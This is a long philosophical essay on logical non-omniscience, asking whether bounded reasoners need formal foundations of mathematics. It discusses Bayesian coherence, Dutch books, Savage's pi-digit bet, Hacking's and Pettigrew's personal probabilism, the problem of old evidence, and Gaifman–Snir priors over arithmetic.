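# Logical non-omniscience, the Bayesian ideal and the need for formal foundations of mathematics

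## The question and the ideas it needs

Logical omniscience is the property of being certain of every logical truth and of every logical consequence of what one is certain of. A logically omniscient reasoner has no use for proofs, because it already knows whatever they would show, and it immediately sees any contradiction among its assumptions. People and computers have to derive consequences one after another. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares logic to a tree that grows from a seed of axioms and never finishes growing. A bounded reasoner, one with limited time and memory, knows only some of the tree's branches.

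A hidden inconsistency is a contradiction that follows from a reasoner's assumptions but that the reasoner has not derived. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of exponents n for which he took 2ⁿ − 1 to be prime. The list included 67, but 2⁶⁷ − 1 is 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that the number is not prime, and Frank Nelson Cole gave the two factors in 1903. For more than two centuries, anyone who accepted both the ordinary laws of arithmetic and Mersenne's list had a hidden inconsistency, even though they had enough information to derive the contradiction. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same observation about a chess player who overlooks a checkmate despite knowing how every piece can move, because the player has not put that knowledge together.

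Mathematicians today have a formal foundation, a system of exact axioms and rules in which they can express and prove most of mathematics. The usual one is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC). One possible explanation is that mathematicians need ZFC, or something like it, because they are not omniscient and may not notice when their assumptions are inconsistent.

### The argument

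No standard text sets this reasoning out. Its parts turn up separately, in work on logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from one's beliefs) and in discussions of the foundations of mathematics. A fair reconstruction runs:

1. A logically omniscient reasoner would never hold an inconsistent set of assumptions unawares.
2. Bounded reasoners can.
3. Exact axioms and mechanical rules of inference make derivations checkable, and they show which assumption is at fault when a contradiction appears.
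4. So bounded reasoners need formal foundations, and need them because they are bounded.

Exact axioms may be useful for catching contradictions, but they are needed only if nothing else works as well, which the argument has not shown. One alternative is Paul Christiano's algorithm, the subject of *New report* (2014) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It assigns probabilities to logical sentences and relaxes the demand for consistency in a way meant to suit bounded reasoners. A reasoner built this way would treat its ignorance of logical consequences as another uncertainty to manage. Ordinary mathematical intuition is another alternative. A commenter on the mathematician David Bessis's newsletter asked what ZFC is for, if errors in mathematics stay local and mathematicians can repair a proof by going back to the concepts behind it.

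A foundation is a single formal system for nearly all branches of mathematics, but a separate system for each branch would already make derivations checkable. Probably the best reason for wanting a single system is that mathematicians carry results from one branch into another, and assumptions that are consistent separately may contradict one another when combined. This reason is an addition to the original argument, though, and someone who accepts the first three premises could reject it.

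In the strict sense of "need", the claim is that bounded reasoners cannot reason well without a formal foundation. One clear case of good mathematics without foundations would refute this, and the LessWrong post *Thinking as the Crow Flies* points to all the mathematics that people did before formal logic. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson argue that a proof can have epistemic value without being formalizable, and that being formalizable does not guarantee such value.

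A weaker claim is that bounded reasoners reason more reliably with a foundation than without one. Past successes without a foundation do not refute this, because the claim is about rates of error. Testing it would require comparing the mistakes of people who had foundations with those of people who did not. Another possibility is that groups need foundations, because bounded reasoners may be unable to share or check one another's results without common axioms and rules. Someone working alone might get by on good intuition, but a thousand people who build on each other's theorems need a way to settle whether a disputed proof is sound, and they cannot do that by comparing intuitions if they disagree.

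The word "because" raises a separate problem, since axioms are used to fix a subject matter as well as to catch mistakes. Whether the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees depends on the geometry. They do in Euclid's, but not in the hyperbolic geometry that results from denying his parallel postulate. An omniscient reasoner would know everything that follows from either set of axioms, but could not tell from that which geometry a speaker had in mind. It might therefore want axioms to specify what it is talking about, though only a fallible reasoner would want them to control error. If mathematicians value ZFC mainly because it makes the word "set" definite, they may well need it, but not because they are bounded.

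### Credences and the probability axioms

The omniscient reasoner in the first premise has a standard mathematical model. The Bayesian ideal is a reasoner whose credences (degrees of belief between 0 and 1) obey the probability axioms and change by conditioning on evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the laws of probability, in this role, as coherence constraints on rational degrees of belief. With P(A) for the credence in a sentence A, the axioms are:

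- P(A) ≥ 0 for every sentence A.
- P(A) = 1 if A is a logical truth.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

The axioms thus require certainty about logical truths. This is less obvious in statistics textbooks, which usually assign probabilities to sets of possible outcomes and require only that the set of all outcomes have probability 1. But a logical truth holds in every possible outcome, so it corresponds to the set of all outcomes and has probability 1, whether or not anyone has proved it.

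Certainty also passes from a sentence to its consequences. Suppose that A entails B. Then A and not-B cannot both be true, so P(A or not-B) = P(A) + P(not-B). Since "B or not-B" is a logical truth, P(not-B) = 1 − P(B). No credence exceeds 1, so P(A) + 1 − P(B) ≤ 1, which gives P(A) ≤ P(B). A reasoner that is certain of A must therefore be certain of B, however long the shortest proof of B from A may be. So the Bayesian ideal cannot be certain of every member of an inconsistent set. If it is certain of all but one member, it must be certain that the remaining one is false.

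Conditioning on evidence has the same requirement. By Bayes' theorem, the new credence in a hypothesis H after evidence E is P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E). As the LessWrong overview *Logical Uncertainty* points out, calculating P(E given H) requires knowing what H implies about E. *Logical Induction* (2016) credits I. J. Good and Clark Glymour with the general result that a distribution satisfying both coherence and Bayes' theorem requires logical omniscience.

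The best-known defence of the probability axioms appeals to betting. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, gives the example of Carol, who has credence 0.3 in an event X, 0.3 in an event Y and 0.8 in "X or Y". She therefore considers $3 a fair price for a bet that pays $10 if X happens, $3 for the same bet on Y, and $2 for a bet that pays $10 if neither happens. An opponent buys all three from her for $8. At least one must pay out, so Carol loses at least $2 whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and none can be made against someone whose credences obey the axioms.

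They are safe, however, only if the reasoner obeys all the axioms, including the one about logical truths. Someone in 1700 who trusted Mersenne might have given credence 0.9 to 2⁶⁷ − 1 being prime. That person would have sold for $1 a bet paying $10 if the number was composite, and a buyer who knew its factors could not have lost. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) calls the classical betting constraints implausibly strong because the bookie needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. So the betting defence shows what a bounded reasoner stands to lose to someone who has derived more, but not that such a reasoner ought to match the Bayesian ideal.

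### Three grades of omniscience

How much certainty the axioms demand depends on what counts as a logical truth. The weakest grade, propositional omniscience, covers only truths that follow from the meaning of "and", "or" and "not". Parikh shows how a person can attain it in a small domain. Jill considers three sentences: pandas live in Washington, Quine was born in Ohio, and rabbits are called gavagai at Harvard. She believes the first, and she believes that the other two are both true or both false. That leaves two possible assignments of truth and falsity. She can work out the truth value of any compound of the three sentences under each assignment, and she believes the compound if it is true under both. Three sentences have at most eight assignments to check, but a hundred have more than 10³⁰, too many for any computer to check one by one.

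Deductive omniscience is certainty of everything that one can prove from the axioms one accepts. Someone who had it and accepted Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, would know the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 without calculating. Deductive omniscience also arises in logicians' models of knowledge. In these models, an agent knows a sentence if it is true in every situation compatible with what the agent knows, so the agent also knows everything that follows from the sentences it knows. *Steps out of Logical Omniscience* (Solaki 2017) objects that the brightest mathematician might know all the axioms of set theory without knowing all their consequences.

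Arithmetical omniscience goes further still and requires certainty of every true sentence about the whole numbers, provable or not. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, illustrates the difference. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and a finite calculation in PA will confirm it. If it is true, nobody knows whether PA proves it. An arithmetically omniscient reasoner would know whether the conjecture is true even if PA could not prove it. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that PA, if consistent, cannot prove every arithmetical truth. Aaronson concludes more generally in *Incompleteness ex machina* that no single formal system can give certainty about every arithmetical question.

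The middle grade, deductive omniscience, is the one that matters for the argument, because it would expose Mersenne's mistake at once. Propositional omniscience would not, because calling a number prime is a claim about all smaller numbers, and the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" are not enough to settle a claim of that form. Arithmetical omniscience would also protect against assuming something false that contradicts none of one's other assumptions.

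### Formal systems, consistency and explosion

A formal system consists of a language, some axioms and some rules of inference, stated so exactly that a machine can check any proof. A proof in the system is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules. The machine checks a proof by comparing each sentence with the axioms and rules, which requires no insight. Finding a proof is harder, and for a system as strong as PA no general procedure can even decide whether a given sentence has one. A bounded reasoner can therefore confirm results that it could never have found, and the claim that formal systems help such reasoners rests largely on this difference between checking and finding.

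A system is consistent if no proof in it ends in a contradiction. One such proof shows that the system is inconsistent, but accumulating proofs without a contradiction doesn't show that it is consistent. MathPages, a site of mathematical essays, notes that one can conceive of axioms whose only contradiction concerns something so remote that no one could reach it in practice.

When a contradiction turns up, its proof lists every axiom it depends on. This narrows the search, but the proof establishes only that the listed axioms cannot all be true. People still have to judge which one to give up, so the third premise of the argument is too strong in saying that the system shows which assumption is at fault. According to *On Epistemology of Mathematics*, a post to a mailing list on foundations, people reached ZFC by extending their understanding of finite sets to infinite ones and then resolving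 the contradictions in their intuitions, and no proof checker could have resolved those contradictions for them.

Consistency matters so much in classical logic because of explosion, the rule that every sentence follows from a contradiction. Let B be any sentence at all, and suppose that a system proves both A and not-A. The derivation is short:

1. A (already proved).
2. Not-A (already proved).
3. A or B (from line 1, since "A or B" is true whenever A is).
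4. B (from lines 2 and 3, since one of A and B holds and it is not A).

Some logicians work in paraconsistent logics, which block this derivation, usually by rejecting its last step. In a classical system, though, one contradiction makes every sentence provable. A machine can still check the proofs, but a checked proof is no longer evidence that its conclusion is true.

People do not reason this way. Parikh calls a reasoner incoherent if it denies something that follows from sentences it accepts, and incomplete if it merely fails to accept some such consequence. Someone may believe that all men are equal, that Gandhi and Hitler were men, and that Gandhi and Hitler were not equal, and still not agree that pigs fly. An incoherent reasoner who was also complete would believe everything, including that pigs fly.

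This supports the first premise, since a reasoner that drew every consequence of inconsistent beliefs would believe every sentence and its negation, which is hard to overlook. But it also means that a bounded reasoner with a hidden inconsistency avoids most of the damage, because it draws few consequences from the inconsistency, and nearly all of those may be true. The philosopher of science John Norton remarks that the naive idea of a set as any collection one likes is adequate for virtually all practical purposes, although it leads to a paradox. If inconsistent assumptions can work that well for that long, anyone arguing for foundations has to explain what people stood to lose by using those assumptions.

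### Seven cases

This report tests the argument on seven cases. The first is a bet on a remote digit of pi, an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. The bettor has the axioms and a method and lacks only time, so the case tests whether axioms help with that kind of ignorance. An ideal prior over all sentences of arithmetic, which no computer could calculate, tests whether an omniscient reasoner would still have a use for axioms. Gottlob Frege's system, in which Bertrand Russell found a paradox, tests the claim that exact rules expose a hidden contradiction and show where it came from. The early calculus tests whether mathematicians can reason well for generations without secure foundations. Several later formal systems also proved inconsistent, and their failures indicate how much protection exactness gives by itself. ZFC raises the question of what grounds a bounded reasoner can have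 for trusting a foundation. The Lean proof checker, a program that verifies formal proofs line by line, is a practical test of the claim about sharing and checking results, now that AI systems write some of the proofs.

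## A bet on a remote digit of pi

Leonard Savage saw that the theory of personal probability, the version of the Bayesian ideal that he had helped to found, works poorly for arithmetic. Suppose someone offers you money for naming a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, you would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether one could improve the theory by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking", or whether that would lead to a paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the question in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967, reprinted in 1988) and pointed out that the theory likewise requires you to work out every logical consequence of what you know.

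### What a computation is worth

Suppose a bettor wins $100 for correctly naming a digit of pi that nobody has published, with no penalty for a wrong answer, and computing the digit costs c. A bettor with credence 0.1 in each of the ten possible values expects to win 0.1 × $100 = $10 by guessing. Computing the digit first is worth $100 − c, so it is better than guessing only if c is below $90. In general, if the prize is V and the bettor's highest credence in any value is p, computing is better when c < (1 − p)V. If the bettor learned that the digit was even, p would rise to 0.2 and the limit would fall to $80.

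An ideal Bayesian reasoner would pay nothing to compute the digit. Suppose the digit is 7. That follows from the definition of pi and the axioms for the whole numbers, so the ideal reasoner already has credence 1 in it. With p = 1, the formula that justifies paying $30 for the computation in an ordinary bettor's case gives a price limit of zero. But an ordinary bettor who tries to match the ideal reasoner's credences has to compute the digit at any price. If the computation costs $95, the bettor is left with $5, less than the $10 a guess was worth, and if it costs $500, the bettor loses $400.

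*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) gives an example with higher stakes. Professor Moriarty will explode a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. It is seconds before noon, and Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within Watson's reach. It is obviously rational for Watson to look at the note, but the standard theory counts looking as irrational. The theory treats him as already certain of the right answer, so looking would take a small effort and gain him nothing.

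In Savage's example, a method exists but takes too much work. Hacking distinguishes this from cases where nobody knows a method and cases where somebody does but the decision-maker has no access to it. For some classes of arithmetical question, no general method can exist, so nobody can compute an ideal prior over all of arithmetic.

### The Dutch book and what the bookie knows

A defender of the ideal can answer that the bettor's credences are irrational to begin with, and can prove it with a Dutch book. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) states that with credence p in a sentence, you should pay any amount less than p times the stake for a bet on it. So a bettor with credence 0.9 in a theorem and 0.1 in its negation should pay $9 for a bet that returns $100 if the theorem is false. The bettor then loses $9 in every logically possible situation. The same reasoning applies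 to a credence of 0.1 in each digit. If the digit is 7, then "the digit is 7" is itself a theorem, and a bookie who has computed it can sell the bettor losing bets on the other nine values.

Hacking replies that only someone who has done the proof can be sure of the loss. The bettor has not ruled out that the theorem is false, so as far as the bettor knows, the $9 bet might return $100. In the pi case, suppose the bookie hasn't computed the digit either and sells a $100 bet on each of the ten values. With credence 0.1 in each value, the bettor pays at most $100 for all ten bets, and exactly one of them returns $100, so the bookie cannot count on a profit. With credence 0.2 in each, the bettor pays nearly $200 for the same $100. Anyone, including the bettor, can foresee that loss without computing the digit, as long as they know that a decimal digit has exactly one value.

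Hacking therefore replaces logical possibility with personal possibility, where something is personally possible for you if you do not know it to be false. On this proposal, as formulated in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Dogramaci, 2018), you need to be certain of a logical truth only when you know that it is one, and you need to add the credences of two alternatives only when you know that they exclude each other. The relevant opponent is then a bookie who knows no more logic than you do.

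Hacking's theory requires no minimum level of logical competence. Skipper and Bjerring point out in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* that Hacking puts no closure conditions on personal possibility, so someone can know A, know that A implies B, and still count B as possibly false. They also cite Ellery Eells's objection that if the bookie must be as ignorant as the bettor, a person is rational as long as they are unaware of any incoherence. A bettor who gives each digit credence 0.2 and never adds the numbers up would count as rational.

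Pettigrew develops Hacking's idea into a full set of rules, which he calls personal probabilism. A "world" settles the truth or falsity of every sentence that the person has a credence in, and it is personally possible if the person has not yet ruled it out through experience and reasoning. Bruno de Finetti proved that credences are safe from Dutch books over a given collection of worlds exactly when they are a weighted average of the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) in those worlds. If the collection contains all the logically possible worlds, this condition yields the ordinary probability axioms. Pettigrew instead requires credences to be a weighted average over the personally possible worlds.

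His example has three sentences, A, B and C, where C is the sentence "A or B". Someone who has not looked at how the sentences are built has eight open worlds, and any credences are allowed, including 0.8 in A and 0.3 in C. Seeing that C is "A or B" eliminates four of these worlds. The credence in C must now be at least as high as the credence in each of A and B, and no higher than the sum of the two. If the person then learns that A and B cannot both be true, that eliminates one more world, and the credence in C must equal the sum. The probability axioms start to apply one at a time, as the person learns the logic behind them.

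Dogramaci objects that norms of this type are vacuous, because any proposition could be one that somebody has not ruled out. Pettigrew replies that this confuses two claims. There may be no sentence that everyone must be certain of, but each person must still be certain of any sentence whose falsity they have ruled out. Pettigrew has taught logic for years and has proved many times that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", so he would be irrational if some mental malfunction left him with credence 0.5 in that implication. This answers Dogramaci but not Eells, since someone who has never reasoned about anything has ruled nothing out and so cannot violate the norm.

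A different response is to treat incoherence as a matter of degree. Elga and Rayo mention work by Teddy Seidenfeld and co-authors (2012) that keeps de Finetti's setting, in which a person names betting rates for various quantities, but allows the rates to be incoherent. One can then compare how badly people's rates expose them to loss. The bettor with credence 0.2 in each digit pays about $200 to get $100 back, a sure loss of half the outlay. A bettor with credence 0.11 in each digit pays about $110 and loses about an eleventh of it. This measure ranks bettors' logical competence without setting a threshold for it. But the bettor with credence 0.1 in each digit scores perfectly against a bookie who doesn't know the digit and badly against one who does, so the measure still depends on whose knowledge one uses.

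### Old evidence

Mathematical discovery can also change what people think about the physical world. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that the point of Mercury's orbit nearest the sun advances slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity accounts for the excess, which made him and others more confident in the theory. Bayes' theorem seems to rule out this increase in confidence. Let H be the theory and E the advance. Everyone was already certain of E, so P(E) = 1 and P(E given H) = 1, and the new credence in H is 1 × P(H) / 1 = P(H), the same as before. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, describes this "problem of old evidence" as the problem of new explanation of common knowledge.

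Daniel Garber proposed in 1983 that what Einstein learned was the logical fact that H entails E. Garber treats "H entails E" as a further sentence that can have any credence, and the reasoner conditions on it in the ordinary way. The table gives invented credences for someone who is already certain of E.

| Is the theory true? | Does it entail the advance? | Credence before the derivation | Credence after |
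|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Yes | No | 0.1 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| No | No | 0.5 | 0 |

Learning that the theory entails the advance removes two rows and multiplies the credences in the remaining two by 2.5, so that they add up to 1 again. Confidence in the theory rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Pettigrew shows that the extra sentence is necessary, because without it, learning the entailment could only rule out the case in which H is true and E is false. Someone certain of E already gives that case credence 0, so ruling it out changes nothing.

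Garber's reasoner works in a small language suited to one problem and is propositionally omniscient within it. Skipper and Bjerring think this assumes far too much, since even a small language contains logical truths too complex for any person to recognize. They also think that people fall short of omniscience because their resources for reasoning are limited, and that restricting the language doesn't represent this limit. Garber's theory suits the pi bettor, who can have credence 0.1 in "arithmetic entails that the digit is 7", but it would not suit Watson, whose problem may be purely propositional.

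### Chains of obvious steps

Hacking's rules seem too weak and Garber's too strong. The natural compromise is to require people to respect only the obvious entailments. For example, anyone who understands "and" should be no more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny.

Elga and Rayo prove that no single set of credences can do this. Suppose A₁ obviously entails A₂, A₂ obviously entails A₃, and so on up to Aₙ. If a person respects each step, their credence never falls along the chain, so their credence in A₁ is at most their credence in Aₙ. But the entailment from A₁ to Aₙ may not be obvious, as in a long proof made of short steps. A person who respects every obvious step therefore respects the whole proof without having seen it. Letting the credence drop by a thousandth at each step would avoid this for a proof of a thousand steps, since there would be no lower limit on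 the credence in its conclusion, but it would also permit someone to be slightly more confident of "sunny and windy" than of "sunny", a mistake of the sort the requirement was meant to exclude.

Elga and Rayo's own solution gives a person several sets of credences, each for use in different circumstances. They introduce it with a crossword puzzle that asks for a six-letter word ending in M-T. Two solvers know the word "dreamt" and can spell it. One fills it in at once and the other is stuck, although he would say yes immediately if asked whether "dreamt" ends in M-T. He can access the information when answering that question but not when solving the puzzle. They represent such a person by an access table, which lists kinds of situation and gives a coherent set of credences for each. In each situation, the person should choose whatever has the highest expected utility by the credences in that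 row.

Logical competence then means that each obvious entailment is available in the right row, when the person is attending to the sentences involved. No row has to contain them all. Take a bet that Moriarty arranges for Watson, costing £5 and paying £100 if this sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S and not-W) or S) and not-(W and S) and ((S and W) or W)

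The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson doesn't see that at a glance and gives it a fair chance of being true. He then looks at its parts one at a time. He sees that the first bracket is true exactly when S is, that the last bracket is true exactly when W is, and that the middle part rules out S and W both being true. At each step he conditions every row of his table on the new piece of logical information. By the end, every row gives the sentence probability 0, so he declines the bet.

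The simple version of this theory still demands a lot, because in any situation a person's credences must fit together for "and", "or" and "not" applied to the sentences they have in mind. Elga and Rayo credit Dogramaci with a counterexample from poker. A player is thinking about whether the next card will be an ace (4/52) and whether it will be a heart (13/52), and knows that one card is both. Coherence requires credence 16/52 in "an ace or a heart", but many players would need a moment to work that out. Elga and Rayo accept the point and expect any realistic account of what is obvious to people to be too messy for a neat formula.

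Skipper and Bjerring keep a single set of credences and look at what a person can infer with the resources available. In their example, someone wants to ask the boss for a raise, knows that the boss is in a generous mood only if she cycled to work, sees no bicycle in the rack, and puts off the request. A theory of limited reasoners should require people to be able to make this inference. The resources can be thought of as a limit on the number of inferences a person can make. Someone with a limit of five is expected to recognize a consequence five steps away, but not one fifty steps away. The chain argument does not lead to omniscience here, because each step uses up some of the available inferences. The competence required grows with the limit and becomes omniscience only when there is no limit.

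A budget, however, only limits what the bettor can work out. Savage asked what is worth working out, which also depends on the price of the computation. Someone who can afford a $95 computation could find the digit but should still guess, because knowing it is worth less than $95.

Dogramaci also discusses rules for revising credences over time, and adds a condition about interest taken from Gilbert Harman. Beliefs take up room in memory, and nobody who knows that birds fly has to infer that birds fly or the moon is made of cheese. On Dogramaci's view, people are required to believe something only if they are interested in it, or ought to be, and it is either a simple consequence of what they know or one they have recognized. They must also revise their credences as they obtain proofs. The pi bettor is interested in the digit, but no simple step leads to it, so a credence of 0.1 breaks no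 rule. The theory handles long chains of inference less well than single steps. If people ought to be interested in a conclusion, perhaps they ought to be interested in every step on the way to it, and then their only excuse for not believing it is the time the steps take.

Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, doubts that adjusting the credences solves the problem. He explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b is 10a + b, or 9a + (a + b), and 9a is always divisible by 3. He told her nothing new. Like his chess player, she already had all the information, but not in the form required. In models like Pettigrew's, which admit logically impossible worlds, this is uncertainty about which world is actual. Schwarz asks what the impossible world would be like, since the chess player surely doesn't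 imagine a world in which the opponent's bishop cannot move.

Schwarz finds fragmented beliefs more promising, but too crude. People can often combine two or three facts but fail with seven or eight, and he knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this. He would like a theory of how a reasoner stores and retrieves information, one that allows for facts that are badly indexed or hard to convert from one format to another. He isn't sure such a theory is possible without going into the details of a particular mind. His proposal also doesn't yet specify how much logic a rational person must know. It may not help much with the pi bet, because even a reasoner with a perfect memory would have to compute the digit.

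### Deciding whether to think

Elga and Rayo come closest to answering Savage. When Moriarty's associate offers the bet, Watson can accept it, refuse it or think first, and they assign an expected utility to thinking as they do to the other options. Suppose he gives the sentence credence 0.2. Accepting immediately is worth 0.2 × £100 − £5 = £15. If he works out the answer first, he will accept only if the sentence is true, which by his present credences is worth 0.2 × £95 = £19. So he should think first if doing so costs him less than £4. Watson can also use this rule to choose each step of his thinking, by asking whether examining a new part of the sentence is likely to teach him more than re-examining an old one.

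The paradox that Savage feared does appear, as a regress. Working out whether thinking is worth £4 also takes thought, and so does deciding whether to work that out. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that at some point a person must simply choose. They soften the difficulty by treating expected utility as a standard that a theorist applies to Watson from outside, so he can meet it without calculating anything. A person can therefore be rational about whether thinking is worth the money, even though they cannot have calculated everything that being rational involves.

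Pettigrew applies a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967 to logical facts, to explain when we may criticize people for their logical ignorance. Roughly, if evidence is free, a reasoner who conditions on it and maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at it before deciding. In the pi bet, someone who guesses the digit when computing it would cost $1 has made a mistake, but someone who guesses when it would cost $95 has not. This gives people some reason to work out logical facts, which coherence alone did not. Pettigrew still requires omniscience of ideal agents, which have no limits on computation, processing or storage. For them c is zero, so they should compute everything that could affect a decision.

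All these calculations use the reasoner's own credences, which is a serious weakness in dealing with hidden inconsistencies. The bettor values computing the digit at (1 − p)V, so a bettor who is certain of the wrong digit has p = 1 and sees no value in computing it. Similarly, someone in 1700 who was certain that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was prime would have had no reason to spend any money looking for its factors. People who follow a theory on which they should think where they expect to learn something will rarely check the assumptions they trust most.

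### The ideal as a standard to approach

Many Bayesians accept that nobody is logically omniscient but still judge people by that standard. David Christensen and Declan Smithies have defended this view at length, and Dogramaci examines their arguments. In Christensen's main example, Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger and that she is near one, but she is not confident that she is in danger. Her thinking has gone wrong in a way that Cherry's has not, since Cherry shares the general belief but doesn't know that Kelly is near a cub. So respecting logic is part of good thinking in a way that knowing every fact is not. Christensen concludes that removing all failures like Kelly's leads, in the limit, to logical omniscience.

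Dogramaci answers that Kelly ought to care whether she is in danger, while most logical consequences are of no concern to anyone. He also separates two meanings of "ideal". In the first, an epistemologist can ignore limits of memory and time, as a physicist ignores friction, but this doesn't show that real people ought to be omniscient. In the second, an ideal person obeys every rule of rationality perfectly, but might still be slow, because "calculate faster" is not one of those rules.

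A popular argument for the ideal appeals to accuracy. Suppose the digit is 7 and we score credences by adding up their squared distances from the truth. A credence of 0.1 in every digit scores 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9, while the omniscient credences score a perfect 0. The digit is 7 in every logically possible world, so the omniscient credences are more accurate in all of them. Dogramaci grants this but denies that it matters, because an accurate belief, such as a lucky guess, need not be rational.

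Christensen also compares rationality with chess. Garry Kasparov is an excellent player who still falls short of ideal play, and nobody finds that standard absurd just because it is out of reach. Dogramaci replies that a chess player has to make some move, whereas a thinker can usually decline to form an opinion. This reply fails in Savage's example, because the bettor has to name a digit and one answer is best. But the comparison still supports the ideal less than it seems to, because tournament games are timed, and a player who spent the whole afternoon finding the perfect tenth move would lose on time. Similarly, the bettor who pays $95 ends up with better credences but less money. Omniscience makes sense as a standard for grading the credences people already have, but trying to get closer to it is not always advisable.

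### Whether axioms help

None of these theories requires the reasoner to have formal axioms for mathematics, though they do presuppose some logic. Pettigrew assumes that classical logic is correct and that people are uncertain only about what follows from what. His reasoner can eliminate a possibility by drawing up a truth table, believing a logic tutor or finding a formal proof. Proofs matter more for Dogramaci, who holds that people come to know logical truths by acquiring proofs and then have a duty to be certain of those truths. But the proofs need not be formal. Einstein had no formal system for his theory of gravity when he learned, as Garber says he did, that it entails the motion of Mercury.

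Axioms are of almost no use to someone betting on a remote digit of pi. They already determine the digit, but the bettor lacks the time to work it out. For some problems, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Finding the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 took centuries, but confirming them takes one multiplication. The pi bettor doesn't have this advantage. By the usual methods, a line-by-line proof that a remote digit is 7 would be about as long as the computation itself, so even a bettor who was given the proof would need a long time to check it.

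Elga and Rayo discuss Gottlob Frege, who did have exact axioms. He understood the logical system he had invented, and he could take each of its obvious steps when he attended to the right sentences. But he did not know the system was inconsistent until Bertrand Russell wrote to him and pointed out the instance that contained the contradiction. Exact rules made that step easy to verify, but they did not help Frege find it.

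Axioms may be more useful to a reasoner who is certain of something false. Someone maximizing expected utility has no reason to recheck a result they are certain of, but a rule that every result must have a proof would require them to check it anyway. This supports routine checking in general, and formal proof is only one way to do it. People who compute pi to record lengths check some of the digits with a second formula, which catches errors without anyone having to write down axioms.

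## An ideal prior over all sentences of arithmetic

It is harder to say what an ideal Bayesian mathematician would believe about arithmetic in general than about the digits of pi, because a known method will produce any digit of pi, given enough time, but no method settles every question of arithmetic. Such a reasoner needs a prior, the credences it holds before it receives any evidence, and this prior would have to cover every sentence about the whole numbers, from "7 is prime" to Goldbach's conjecture.

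Philosophers met this problem while trying to formalize scientific reasoning. Rudolf Carnap proposed an inductive logic that would measure how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis by assigning probabilities to the sentences of a formal language. His language could name individuals and describe their properties, but it had no words for "all" and "some". Hilary Putnam demanded that the language of any such logic be rich enough to express the hypotheses of science, and that people be able to access the probabilities. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, take the first demand to require at least the language of arithmetic, since scientific hypotheses are mathematical. They take the second to mean that, ideally, a computer could calculate the probabilities, because Putnam thought of an inductive logic as the design for a learning machine. They prove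 that the natural ways of meeting the first demand make it impossible to meet the second.

### The Gaifman–Snir axioms

Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, begin with the language of arithmetic and add symbols for observable facts. For example, H(n) might mean that toss n of a coin lands heads. The combined language can express the hypothesis that every toss with a prime number lands heads, or that the results follow a rule a computer could carry out. Each possible world settles how every toss lands. The whole numbers are the same in all worlds, and so are the truths about them. A probability function P has to satisfy three axioms:

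1. If A is true in every world, then P(A) = 1.
2. If no world makes both A and B true, then P(A ∨ B) = P(A) + P(B).
3. P(∃x F(x)) = sup { P(F(0) ∨ F(1) ∨ … ∨ F(n)) : n = 0, 1, 2, … }.

Here ∨ means "or", and ∃x F(x) means that at least one number x has the property F. Under the third axiom, the Gaifman condition, the probability of ∃x F(x) is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one number from 0 to n has F. For example, the probability of at least one head in n tosses of a fair coin is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which approaches 1, so "some toss lands heads" has probability 1.

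A sentence of pure arithmetic does not mention the tosses, so it is true in every world or in none. The first axiom gives it probability 1 if it is true. If it is false, its negation has probability 1, so the sentence has probability 0. Anyone with these credences is arithmetically omniscient.

Arithmetic cannot define such a function. Gödel showed how to give every sentence a code number, so that formulas about numbers can also describe sentences. A formula defines P if, for the code of any sentence and any number n, it picks out a fraction within 1/2ⁿ of the sentence's probability. The proof that no formula does this is short:

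1. Suppose that some formula defines P.
2. Among arithmetical sentences, the true ones have probability 1 and the false ones have probability 0.
3. So arithmetic can express "for every n, the nth approximation to the probability of sentence s is within 1/2ⁿ of 1", and for arithmetical sentences this holds of exactly the true ones.
4. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic.

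Tarski's theorem rests on a version of the liar paradox. If a formula for truth existed, Gödel's coding would yield a sentence equivalent to "the sentence with code n is not true", where n is its own code. That sentence would be true if and only if it was not true. Approximating the probabilities does not avoid the problem, because an arithmetical sentence can only have probability 0 or 1, so an approximation accurate to within a quarter would already distinguish true sentences from false ones.

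Being undefinable is much worse than being uncomputable. No computer can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But arithmetic can define the set of programs that stop, because "program p stops" means that some number encodes a finished run of p. Formulas that alternate "some" and "all" more times can define sets that are further from computable. No formula of arithmetic, however many times it alternates, defines a Gaifman–Snir function.

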